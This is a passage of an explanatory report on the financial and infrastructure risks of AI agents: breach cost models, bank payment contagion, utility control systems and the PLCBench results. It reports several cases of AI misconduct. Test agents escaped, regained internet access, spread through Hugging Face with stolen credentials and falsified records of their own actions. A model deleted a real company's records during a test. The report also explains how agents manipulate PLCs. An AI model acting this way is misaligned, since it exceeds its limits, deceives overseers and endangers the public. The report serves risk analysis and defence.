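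These two cases are weaker evidence of safety than they look. A victim of fraud can seldom tell which theft the criminal's information came from, and a criminal can wait years before using it. More importantly, the thief seems to have kept the data private in both cases, because the FBI caught one and the other was apparently a government. If an agent left bank records on a public page, every fraudster who found the page could copy them.

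### A worked example for 50 million customers

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the cost of such a theft:

Loss = N × (c + p × v) + F

N is the number of customers. For each customer, c is the cost of notifying them and monitoring their credit, p is how much the theft raises the chance that somebody misuses their data, and v is the average loss when that happens. F is the total penalties. The result combines the losses of customers, lenders and the bank, and doesn't show who ends up paying.

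The example assumes a bank with 50 million customers and uses these figures:

- **Notification and monitoring: $5 per customer.** Capital One's response cost roughly $1 per person affected. At the other extreme, the US Office of Personnel Management, which lost the records of about 22 million people in 2015, had committed $421 million to protection services by late 2018, or about $19 each. Only about 3 million people used them.
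- **Extra chance of misuse: 1%.** GAO cites a survey in which about 1% of people had a new account opened in their name, or suffered something similar, within a year. The example assumes that the theft doubles this usual risk for one year.
- **Loss per victim: $1,800.** This is the average insurance payout to victims of the 2015 theft. It is a shaky figure, because only about 61 people had received one.
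- **Penalties: $200 million.** Capital One paid $80 million, and Equifax $275 million to governments. Money for customers is left out, because it pays for losses that the formula has already counted.

Each customer then costs $5 + 0.01 × $1,800 = $23, which comes to $1.15 billion for 50 million customers. Penalties bring the total to $1.35 billion. Changing one figure at a time, with the others held fixed, shows how much depends on each:

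| Figure changed | Low value | Total loss | High value | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and monitoring | $1 | $1.15 billion | $19 | $2.05 billion |
| Extra chance of misuse | 0% | $0.45 billion | 5% | $4.95 billion |
| Loss per victim | $900 | $0.90 billion | $3,600 | $2.25 billion |
| Penalties | $80 million | $1.23 billion | $275 million | $1.43 billion |

The chance of misuse affects the total cost far more than any other factor. The low value matches Capital One, where investigators found no fraud, and the high value assumes that the usual risk stays doubled for five years. Fraud costs more than notification and monitoring once it reaches about one customer in 360. The chance of misuse also has the least evidence behind it, and the survey dates from 2016, before criminals could use AI to work through a stolen list. The total could therefore depend more on whether the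 agent publishes the records or leaves them in a protected log than on how many customers the bank has.

The example uses the prices of the time and assumes that the bank cancels stolen logins and cards before anyone uses them to spend money. It excludes distress, lost time, blackmail and espionage. Some of these harms fall heavily on a few people. In the 2016 survey, most victims of identity theft resolved their problems within a day, but about 1% needed six months or more, and about 10% reported severe emotional distress. The example also covers only the copying of data, since altered records or halted payments would cause different losses.

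### Whether one more theft matters

Much of this data has already leaked, which is a good reason to expect less harm from another theft. Krebs on Security pointed out in 2020 that criminals could already buy the Social Security numbers and birth dates of a great many Americans. One customer who objected to the Capital One settlement complained that its credit monitoring added little, because he was already entitled to the same service from Equifax after having his "sensitive information leaked twice". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia overruled his objection, partly because different companies provided the two services and both could be useful.

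Accepting the objection means using a lower extra chance of misuse in the worked example. If that chance fell from 1% to 0.1%, the total would drop from $1.35 billion to $540 million. Most of that would be notification costs and penalties, which the bank would face no matter how many times its customers' details had leaked before.

The objection that criminals already have this data is strongest for identity numbers and dates of birth, and much weaker for the rest of what a bank holds. The Equifax breach exposed few card numbers, and the Capital One breach exposed only fragments of customers' transactions. Most criminals don't have a customer's complete, recent payment history, which would let them pose as the bank or as a builder the customer is about to pay. Many of a bank's younger customers were children when the earlier leaks happened, so this theft could be the first to expose their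 identity numbers.

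## When a bank's records or payments stop being reliable

An AI agent that altered a bank's records or disabled its payment system could harm other banks the same day. Those banks would not receive payments they had counted on, and their own depositors might start to worry. If the agent had entered a supplier that many banks share, all of those banks could lose a service at once. By contrast, a bank whose customer data has leaked can still open the next morning with correct balances and working payments, and most of the harm falls on its own customers.

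Nobody has reported an AI agent causing any of this. However, the security company CrowdStrike believes that a person in China used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The evidence on how trouble spreads between banks comes from older attacks by people and from a simulation by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

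### Why altered records are worse than stolen ones

If an intruder changes balances or payment records, the bank can no longer rely on its own figures, as it still could if the intruder had only copied them. Suppose an agent altered the balances of 1,000 accounts at a bank with 50 million. More than 99.99% of the balances would still be right, but until the bank had found the 1,000 altered ones, it could not be sure that any given balance was correct.

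The bank would have to stop and reconcile its records, which means comparing them with other evidence until the figures agree. It would first need to find out when the tampering began, then restore a copy from before that date and rebuild every later transaction from the records of other banks, card networks and the central bank. Transfers between two customers of the same bank would be especially hard to check, since no other institution has a record of them.

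An intruder who had been inside for months would make all this harder, because recent backups would also contain the altered figures. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, by the New York Fed economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), cites industry figures showing that financial firms took more than half a year, on average, to identify a breach.

Stopping payments is a drastic step for a bank, but continuing could be worse. Payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, are final, so a bank that sends one based on a false balance cannot simply take it back. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore thought a bank with corrupted data was unlikely to keep paying. In the first version of their study, they called the reconciliation that could follow "unprecedented", according to Dark Reading's *NY Fed Reveals Implications of Cyberattack on US Financial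 System* (2020).

The British government's National Risk Register considers an even worse case, described in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). In this worst-case planning scenario, which is not a forecast, attackers target financial infrastructure and overwrite the data on its hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money in large numbers.

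The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, shows on a smaller scale what false payment orders can do. The thieves sent fraudulent messages over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and moved more than $100 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account at the New York Fed. The New York Fed's records correctly showed the payments it had made, but Bangladesh Bank had never ordered them. Investigators had a limited set of orders to check because the theft involved a single account. False orders scattered among a large bank's ordinary payments would be much harder to find.

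An agent could damage records even if it wasn't after money. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company during its test, and the July agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. A bank might also have to stop operating even if an agent had changed nothing. Once the bank knew that an intruder had been able to alter its ledger, it would have to prove that the ledger was still correct. Hugging Face had to check its published software in a similar way in July, but it could keep its site running while it did so.

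### When expected payments do not arrive

Banks pay one another out of reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. In 2018 they sent about $2.8 trillion over Fedwire on an average day, while their combined reserves were between $1.8 trillion and $2.3 trillion. Banks can send more than they hold because money that arrives in the morning can go out again in the afternoon. The five most active banks accounted for nearly half of all payments, so a failure at any of them would leave many others short of reserves.

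Eisenbach and colleagues used the 2018 payment records to estimate how short of money other banks would run. In their simulation, an attack stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a whole day. The bank still receives payments, because Fedwire moves the money when the sender's request arrives, whether or not the receiving bank's computers are working.

A small example with three invented banks shows what follows. Bank A starts the day with $40 billion in reserves, B with $20 billion and C with $12 billion. They owe one another these payments, in billions of dollars:

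| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 15 | 5 |
| From B | 12 | – | 6 |
| From C | 7 | 4 | – |

On a normal day, B receives $19 billion, pays out $18 billion and finishes with $21 billion. If A cannot send, B receives only C's $4 billion and finishes with 20 + 4 − 18 = $6 billion. C finishes with 12 + 6 − 11 = $7 billion. The missing $20 billion is in A's account at the central bank, so nobody has lost any money, but B and C cannot use it.

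The economists counted a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day were more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days:

Threshold = average − 2 × standard deviation

Suppose that B usually holds $20 billion and C $12 billion, each with a standard deviation of $3 billion. B's threshold is then $14 billion and C's is $6 billion, so B is impaired and C narrowly escapes. However, B may notice the shortage during the day and hold back the $6 billion it owes C:

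| Reserves at the end of the day ($ billion) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 39 | 21 | 12 |
| A cannot send | 59 | 6 | 7 |
| A cannot send, and B does not pay C | 59 | 12 | 1 |
| Impaired below | – | 14 | 6 |

By protecting itself, B doubles its reserves but is still impaired, and it pushes C well below the threshold too.

In the real network, an attack on one of the five most active banks impaired about 6% of the other banks on average, meaning they ended the day unusually short of reserves. Those banks were mostly large, and together they held 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. On the worst days the share was close to half. The 38% comes from the 2021 revision of the study. The journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, gives an average of 31%.

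An impaired bank is short of money for the day, which is much less serious than failing. It could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and the attacked bank would still owe it the missing payments. But if the attacked bank's records were so damaged that nobody could establish what it owed, the shortage would become a loss, even though nobody had broken into the impaired bank. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that, for a bank near the top of the range, this loss could be as large as 37% of its tier-1 capital, the core funds a bank has to absorb losses.

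The estimate depends on several assumptions, which do not all push it the same way:

- **The attacked bank sends nothing all day.** If it could send even some payments by another route, fewer banks would run short.
- **The other banks carry on as normal.** If someone warned them early, they could stop paying the attacked bank and keep more of their reserves.
- **The failure lasts one day.** In a longer simulation, the total shortage grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.
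- **Banks hold as much in reserve as they did in 2018.** With larger reserves they could absorb more missed payments, and with smaller ones fewer.
- **The count covers only about half of Fedwire's participants.** The economists left out institutions whose size they did not know, along with any harm to them.

In a second simulation, the economists let banks hold back payments, as B does in the example. A bank stopped paying once the gap between what it had sent and received that day exceeded its largest gap of 2018. Letting banks do this raised the share of impaired banks by only about 1%, because a bank that holds back payments helps itself but harms others. But many more payments failed to go through. Excluding those of the attacked bank, they were worth about three-quarters of a day's US economic output on average. This figure is the value of the payments held up, not of lost output. Most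 were transfers between banks, but some would have been a company's payment to its suppliers or a family's payment for a house.

The impact of an attack also depends on the day. It was about 11% greater than average when the whole system was busy, 25% greater on the attacked bank's own busiest days, and 63% greater on the worst day of the year. A government seeking disruption could study a bank's payments and choose its day. An agent that strayed out of a test would have no reason to pick a particular day, so the average impact is a better guide to an accident.

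Real interruptions have been milder than the simulated ones. In November 2023, ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, a US subsidiary of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The firm settles trades in US government bonds for other companies, exchanging the bonds for cash after a sale. It disconnected the affected systems, and some customers had to send their trades through other firms. The firm said it still cleared the government bond trades made on the day of the attack. The wider market kept working, largely because customers could go elsewhere. They could not easily have done that if one of the five banks at the centre of Fedwire had failed, because other banks would still have been waiting for money it owed them.

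### When depositors doubt their balances

A bank lends out or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them at once. In an ordinary bank run, the customers who withdraw first get their money and those who wait may not, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a cyberattack can weaken this incentive. If the bank's systems are down, it cannot pay anyone, so there is no advantage in being first in line.

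The same attack could start a run, however. Customers might withdraw money from parts of the bank that still worked, or from other banks they feared had the same problem. They might also empty their accounts when the attacked bank reopened. Deposit insurance normally calms customers when a bank is in trouble, but it would help less if the bank could not establish how much it owed each of them.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, described a slower version in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In this hypothetical scenario, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks and other financial firms. Most of the banks suffer only minor losses, and the authorities have to wind up or rescue only one. But worried customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones.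 Credit rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which drives more money away. The money stays in the banking system, but the small banks have to pay more to borrow.

So far, customers have reacted much more calmly than this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that no significant run had followed a cyberattack, and that smaller US banks had seen only "modest and somewhat persistent deposit outflows" after one. This is the best evidence available on how depositors react, and a good reason not to expect a panic after a data theft or a short outage.

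The modest outflows after past cyber incidents are weaker evidence about a bank that cannot confirm its balances. The ESRB notes that most past incidents in finance affected one institution at a time and left the wider system working. The outflows that the IMF measured were also at smaller banks, where customers risk little by staying if the bank's records are sound. A large bank that closed for a week to work out what it owed would give customers a much better reason to leave. Since that has not happened, past outflows cannot show how many would leave.

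### When many banks depend on the same supplier

Banks buy much of their software, computing and payment processing from the same companies. An agent that broke into one of these suppliers might be able to reach its customers, just as the July agents used credentials found on one system to get into the next. The agent could also disrupt many banks without reaching them, because the supplier might have to shut down its systems to remove it.

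Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers in March 2020 after what appears to have been a ransomware attack. Some customers then lost access to payments, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. In December 2023, an attack on the central bank of Lesotho froze the national payment system, as FStech's *Large cyber attack could cause 'cyber run' or market sell-offs, warns IMF* reports. Almost every bank in a country depends on the same payment system, and few countries have a full replacement for it.

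A shared supplier can fail without being attacked. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

The New York Fed economists used regulators' confidential lists of suppliers' customers to estimate how such a failure could affect payments. They chose a supplier that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, and assumed that none of those banks could send payments for a day. On average, banks with 60% of the industry's assets became impaired. This is probably close to a worst case, because a bank that loses one supplier may still have another way to send its most urgent payments.

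Small banks could cause trouble in the same way if enough of them failed together. For 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, the economists found a group of banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose failure would have impaired one of the five most active banks. The group needed 24 banks on average. An agent is unlikely to cause this by accident, because it would have to hit exactly the right banks on the right day. But small banks often have fewer security staff than large ones, and an intruder could reach many of them at once through a shared supplier.

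### The warnings of 2026

Financial authorities were warning about AI before the attack on Hugging Face. In June the ESRB raised its assessment of the cyber risk to the EU's financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe", according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July the ESRB published a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), and the Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). OpenAI's agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

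Both authorities were worried about software repairs as well as attacks. AI models find flaws so quickly that banks have many more to fix. The Bank of England reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Banks normally test each fix before they install it, since a bad one can bring down a payment system. The ESRB warned that banks may have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing a fix they have not properly tested. AI could therefore cause an outage at a bank even if no AI agent broke into it.

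The Bank of England described three ways events might develop. In the best case, banks and their suppliers use AI to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the main burden is the constant work. In the second, the largest banks protect themselves well, but problems at a smaller supplier or in shared software affect several firms at once. In the worst, the number of unfixed flaws rises sharply and attackers use them against many firms together, disrupting payments and trading. The Bank did not say how likely each case was.

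The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities across 24 countries and jurisdictions. In late August, after the July attack, its chair, Andrew Bailey, sent a warning letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's summary (2026), the letter named cyberattacks as the most immediate concern raised by the newest AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Bailey wrote that AI could shake confidence across the whole market, particularly because so many firms depend on a handful of outside providers. He also told financial firms to prepare for several of them to fail at the same time, according to Martin.

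These three warnings agree closely but are not independent. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, and the Bank and the ESRB relied on the same British tests of AI models. None of the three authorities estimated the probability of a crisis or its cost. They base their case on how fast the models are improving and how much banks depend on one another. The evidence for both is strong, but the evidence that depositors would panic is much weaker.

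The Bank of England also noted that problems outside the financial sector could disrupt banks. Their payment systems need electricity and telephone networks, so an attack on a power company could stop payments even at banks that had not been breached.

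## From a utility's servers to a loss of power or water

A break-in at a power company interrupts the electricity supply only if it affects the machinery, or if the company shuts the machinery down for fear of what the intruder might do next. An intruder cannot cut off the power through the company's email.

### What a utility's computers control

A utility's office systems, like a bank's, handle billing, email, payroll and customer records. Its operational technology (OT) runs the pumps, valves, generators and circuit breakers. If the billing system fails for a week, bills go out late but the water keeps flowing.

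Utilities connect their OT to office systems and outside computers because meter readings have to reach the billing department, managers want to see output figures, and engineers and suppliers log in from elsewhere to maintain equipment. Any of these connections could let an intruder through. How far the intruder then gets depends on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. According to SANS, attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in undivided industrial networks, but were slower and easier to detect in well-divided ones.

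A programmable logic controller (PLC) controls the equipment. It is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on or off according to a stored program. Suppose a PLC keeps a water tank between 40% and 80% full. It reads the level, compares it with those limits, switches the pump on or off if necessary, and starts again, usually many times a second. Operators follow the level on a screen in the control room, where they can also change the limits or run the pump themselves. If the screen fails, the PLC keeps controlling the pump. Many plants also have a safety system, a separate controller with its own sensors that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. In this example, it might close the inlet when the tank is 95% full.

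If an intruder blanks the screen or freezes the reading, the operators cannot tell whether the tank is filling normally, so they have to send someone to look or stop the pump to be safe. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked drinking water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the hackers changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods.

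Operators lose control if the PLC stops responding to their commands or starts responding to someone else's. An intruder who raised the upper limit from 80% to 100% could make the tank overflow while the PLC followed its program correctly. The safety system should still close the inlet at 95%.

If the intruder has also disabled the safety system, nobody may notice for months, because the system has no visible effect until something goes wrong. A Russian research institute developed malware called Triton to attack such systems, according to Security Magazine's *MITRE Engenuity releases first ATT&CK evaluations for industrial control systems security tools* (2021). Triton came to light in 2017, when it set off an automatic shutdown at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. If the safety system had failed to act during a real fault, people could have died.

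An intruder may cause several of these losses at once. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, describes the result as "a physical process running in a state nobody in the control room can see" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

### Shutting down as a precaution

In May 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company had no evidence that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls, but it could not rule this out, so it shut the pipeline down and restarted it five days later. Drivers hurried to fill their tanks, and many filling stations ran out of fuel. The US government later wrote new security rules for pipelines.

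The length of the shutdown depended on how quickly Colonial could confirm that the controls were safe. With an AI agent this could take longer, because the July agents spread through Hugging Face within hours and some had learned to falsify their records. A utility's investigators would have to check many machines quickly, using logs they could not fully trust. The company could stop the supply even if the agent never touched a pump or knew it was inside a utility.

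A company that supplies electricity or drinking water would be slower than Colonial to take this step. When a pipeline stops, drivers can still buy the fuel in filling stations' tanks, but customers lose power as soon as a distribution company cuts them off. Such a company would probably prefer to disconnect its OT from the office network and keep running.

*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers recently broke into a UK power plant, which then shut down for four days. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown in late August, so it is unclear whether the hackers shut the plant down or its owners did so as a precaution.

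### Moving from the office to the controls

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected staff logins. They used these logins to reach the control systems, then used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers at one substation after another, while some of the operators watched the cursor move across their screens. They also disabled equipment the companies needed to close the breakers remotely, so engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours.

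The July agents moved through Hugging Face's systems in much the same way, using stolen credentials and connections between networks. But the attackers in Ukraine also had to learn how each company's control system worked, and they had months to do it. An AI agent could need less time, because it can read manuals and examine unfamiliar equipment much faster than a person.

A hacker has already used AI to look for a way from a water utility's office network to its industrial equipment. Dragos' *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes break-ins at Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. One victim was the utility that supplies water to the Monterrey metropolitan area. According to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security,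 Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), the attacker was already inside the utility's office network and used Claude to explore it. Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment and the platform for managing it, then researched how to get in. A person directed the intrusion, so it was not autonomous. The case is good evidence that a model can find the way from a utility's office network to its equipment, but not that it can do anything useful to an attacker once it gets there.

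An agent that had strayed from a test would usually have no reason to make this move. It might do so if the test was to take over a fictional plant that shared a name with a real one. Coincidences of this kind led to several of this year's break-ins.

### Causing an outage by accident

An agent could also accidentally interrupt the supply by sending equipment more traffic than it can handle or commands it was not built for. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to both, so even a failed attack could disrupt essential operations.

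The closest event to this in July happened inside OpenAI, when the agents' heavy use brought down the company's package store. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Nobody outside OpenAI depended on that package store, so the company could take it offline for as long as the repair took. A water company could not do the same with the controller for a city's main pumps unless it had another way to run them. Industrial equipment may also fail under a much lighter load. The package store was a modern server program that failed after days of heavy use by many agents, whereas some PLCs have been in service for decades and were built for a small, predictable flow of messages.

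The July agents' habit of trying everything would be especially dangerous on such a network, because each failed attempt would risk stopping a controller. At Hugging Face, failed attempts had almost no consequences for them.

A controller has already broken this way in a laboratory. In a study published in September, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack from one PLC to a similar model from the same manufacturer. The adapted attack worked, but when the researchers asked Claude to extend it, one of Claude's programs wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled the device. Claude was following the researchers' request, and the damage was accidental. Forescout concluded that an authorised agent making a mistake on a physical system is a more immediate danger than one that decides by itself to attack.

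A contractor's maintenance agent, for example, might write to controllers every day.

### What happened when agents reached a controller

The most informative test so far is *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which connected four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of four industrial processes. Each process involved heating a liquid or keeping one or more tanks filled to the right level. The simulation sent sensor readings to the PLC and responded to its commands, so the PLC behaved as it would in a plant, but without the risk of a real flood or fire.

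Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full. The researchers did not tell it how to communicate with the PLC, which of its stored values mattered, or how the control program worked. The agent could take up to 100 actions in an hour. It succeeded if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds, according to the simulation's records rather than the agent's account.

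The researchers tested five models three times on every combination of PLC and process, which made 240 runs:

| What the agent achieved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed a value stored in the PLC | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

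In 98 runs, the agents could not read any data from the programmable logic controller (PLC), usually because they could not work out how to communicate with it. They had little trouble with the Siemens and Schneider controllers, but read data from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers in only 12 of 60 runs each. Once an agent could read data, it could almost always change it, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes.

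In another 62 runs, the agents changed a relevant value but did not reach the goal. A PLC recalculates its commands in every cycle, so it may overwrite an intruder's change a moment later. The process may also respond slowly, or set off a protective response that undoes the change. In the heating process, for example, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C while the controller worked to lower it, and the control program forced cooling above 135°C. The hardest process had four connected tanks, and the agent had to overfill one while keeping another about half full. In that process, 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value succeeded, compared with 25 of 34 for a single tank.

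OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and at least once on every combination of PLC and process. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Refusals counted as failures, so the gap does not purely reflect skill. GPT-5.5 is older than the models that attacked Hugging Face, so today's best models would probably do better.

More information about the process helped the agents. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs while showing the agent more of the process's internal readings. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. An agent that could see an operator's screens, or the production reports in a utility's office network, might gain a similar advantage.

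These results show that some agents can turn access to a controller into a lasting physical effect without an engineer's help. Every run began with a working connection to the PLC, so the tests did not measure how often an agent would get that access. No operators were watching, and the protective rules ran on the same controller the agent was changing. The researchers also limited how fast an agent could send commands, which ruled out the kind of accidental overload that brought down OpenAI's package store.

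### Tests of the rest of the attack

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, tests more of the route, with seven steps that include sections on an ordinary office network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the newest models available in February 2026 completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and never more than three. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the office sections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

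AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Models went from struggling with the second step to finishing the whole attack in about three months. But the range is small, and the agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

Frenos, Proctor's company, tested planning rather than action. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of their attempts. Sabin reports much lower rates for the others:

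- Three models that Frenos considered to be among the most advanced succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.
- The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%.
- The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

The 90% figure is the share of attempts that produced a workable plan on paper, not the share of utilities that a model could shut down. A real intruder would also have to collect the information that Frenos supplied and then carry out the plan, which PLCBench showed can be the harder part. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused more often. It also sells security testing to industrial companies, so it benefits if they worry about attacks. However, Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and a better one might have raised the scores.

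The Forescout study is a reason for caution about the high scores. The task was to adapt a working attack, which would seem easier than starting from nothing, but the final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model fees. The researchers had to steer Claude away from dead ends and supply missing context. Forescout accepted that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without breaking the controller.

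In PLCBench, by contrast, GPT-5.5 succeeded in most of its runs without help, but the tasks were very different. Forescout's researchers wanted Claude to exploit a software flaw and run its own program on the controller, and they used two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents in PLCBench only had to send ordinary commands to controllers that would accept them. An attacker will normally choose the easier method if a utility has left it open, so the September study is much more reassuring about well-protected controllers than about exposed ones.

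AI has also saved experts time. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant, to improve its defences. They estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. They had prepared some of the tools in advance. When one failed, Claude found another known method and carried on.

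### What attackers are doing with AI now

Criminals and governments have begun using AI against real controllers, mainly to write software. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated programs against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers found controllers reachable from the internet and disguised their programs as ordinary monitoring tools. They were reading data from the controllers and writing to them. Their main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

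The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring the sites and testing their methods to prepare for a later disruption. They did not say who the attackers were. People chose the targets, and AI made the tools quicker and easier to write, so the agencies were not describing an autonomous agent. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have needed to buy a device or study its manuals before attacking it.

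Although the warning concerns human attackers, it matters for autonomous agents too. An attacker can reach a controller on the open internet without going through the utility's office network, so barriers between that network and the controller would not help. An agent that scanned thousands of systems, as an Anthropic research model did during a test, could come across an exposed controller by chance. The owner might not know it was exposed. The agencies warned that outside contractors sometimes set up remote access without the owner realising the risk.

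The warning covers the S7-300 series, which includes one of the four controllers in PLCBench. All 60 runs on that controller read its data, and GPT-5.5 reached the harmful goal in all 12 of its attempts. A utility's S7-300 might have a password or other protection that the laboratory one lacked. Without such protection, communicating with the controller would hardly slow a capable agent down.

### What limits the damage

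The attacks of 2026 have done little physical harm so far. The hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. The shutdown of the British power plant did not affect the wider electricity supply, because other plants could cover for it. People directed these attacks and may have been holding back, but the way utilities work also limited the effects.

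Water systems usually take time to fail. A water tower may hold enough to supply a town for hours after the pumps stop, and a large tank fills slowly, so operators have time to notice the problem and intervene. Grid operators have much less time, because supply and demand must match from one second to the next and an open circuit breaker immediately cuts off the customers behind it. An attacker with the same skill at manipulating controllers could therefore do damage faster at a power company than at a water utility.

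Staff can often run equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine, but only if it still has manual controls and the company has enough people who know how to use them. A utility that has automated its remote pumping stations may have a handful of engineers for dozens of sites. They could easily deal with one broken station, but not with thirty on the same night. Sabin notes that many utilities are already short of staff and money.

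A separate safety system can prevent an explosion or a burst tank even if the intruder controls everything else. It often does this by shutting the process down, which protects people and machinery but still interrupts the supply. It also responds only to the dangers its designers expected. In PLCBench, the control program started to empty the single tank at 90%, but the harmful goal began at 85%, so an agent could reach that goal without triggering the response. In the process that combined heating with filling, the program reacted to a high level but left the heater on. Those rules were part of the ordinary controllers, not a separate safety system, but harm can occur below any fixed limit.

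The last obstacle is that no two sites are quite alike. They use different makes of controller, and even identical controllers store different values in different places. An attacker who has learned to stop one waterworks may have to start again at the next. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there could be "just 12 of any given system in the world". In the past, this variety made many sites hardly worth attacking.

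AI weakens this protection more than the others. Wieczorek estimated that studying an unusual system with an AI model takes "$3 and three minutes". Forescout needed more than $500 and a working day, which suggests that his estimate was too low, at least for difficult attacks. But the agents in PLCBench did not know the controllers' settings in advance, and GPT-5.5 still worked out enough to succeed on all four. Zhou and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar equipment slows an agent down but should not count as a lasting defence.

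AI does not make a tank drain faster or stop an engineer from turning a valve, so to cause a large outage, an agent would have to affect many sites at once, or a few important ones, before staff could respond. The July agents shared working methods as they found them, which makes an attack on many sites at once easier to imagine than in 2015. This is still a supposition, because nobody has tested a group of agents against a whole utility.

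### What an outage would cost

Economists often estimate the cost of a power cut from the amount of electricity that customers wanted and did not get:

Cost = load lost × hours × value per unserved unit

The load lost is the power that customers were using, in megawatts (MW). Multiplying it by the length of the outage gives the unserved energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). The value per unit is how much avoiding the loss of each MWh is worth to customers. It is far higher than the price of electricity because, without power, factories lose output and shops lose sales.

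Suppose an intrusion cuts off 1,200 MW, roughly the average demand of a million American homes, for 8 hours. The unserved energy is 1,200 × 8 = 9,600 MWh. At an assumed value of $10,000 per MWh, the outage costs 9,600 × $10,000 = $96 million. That value equals $10 per kilowatt-hour, dozens of times what an American household pays for electricity.

The answer depends heavily on how long the outage lasts and what value the calculation uses. With the load fixed at 1,200 MW, the cost in millions of dollars would be:

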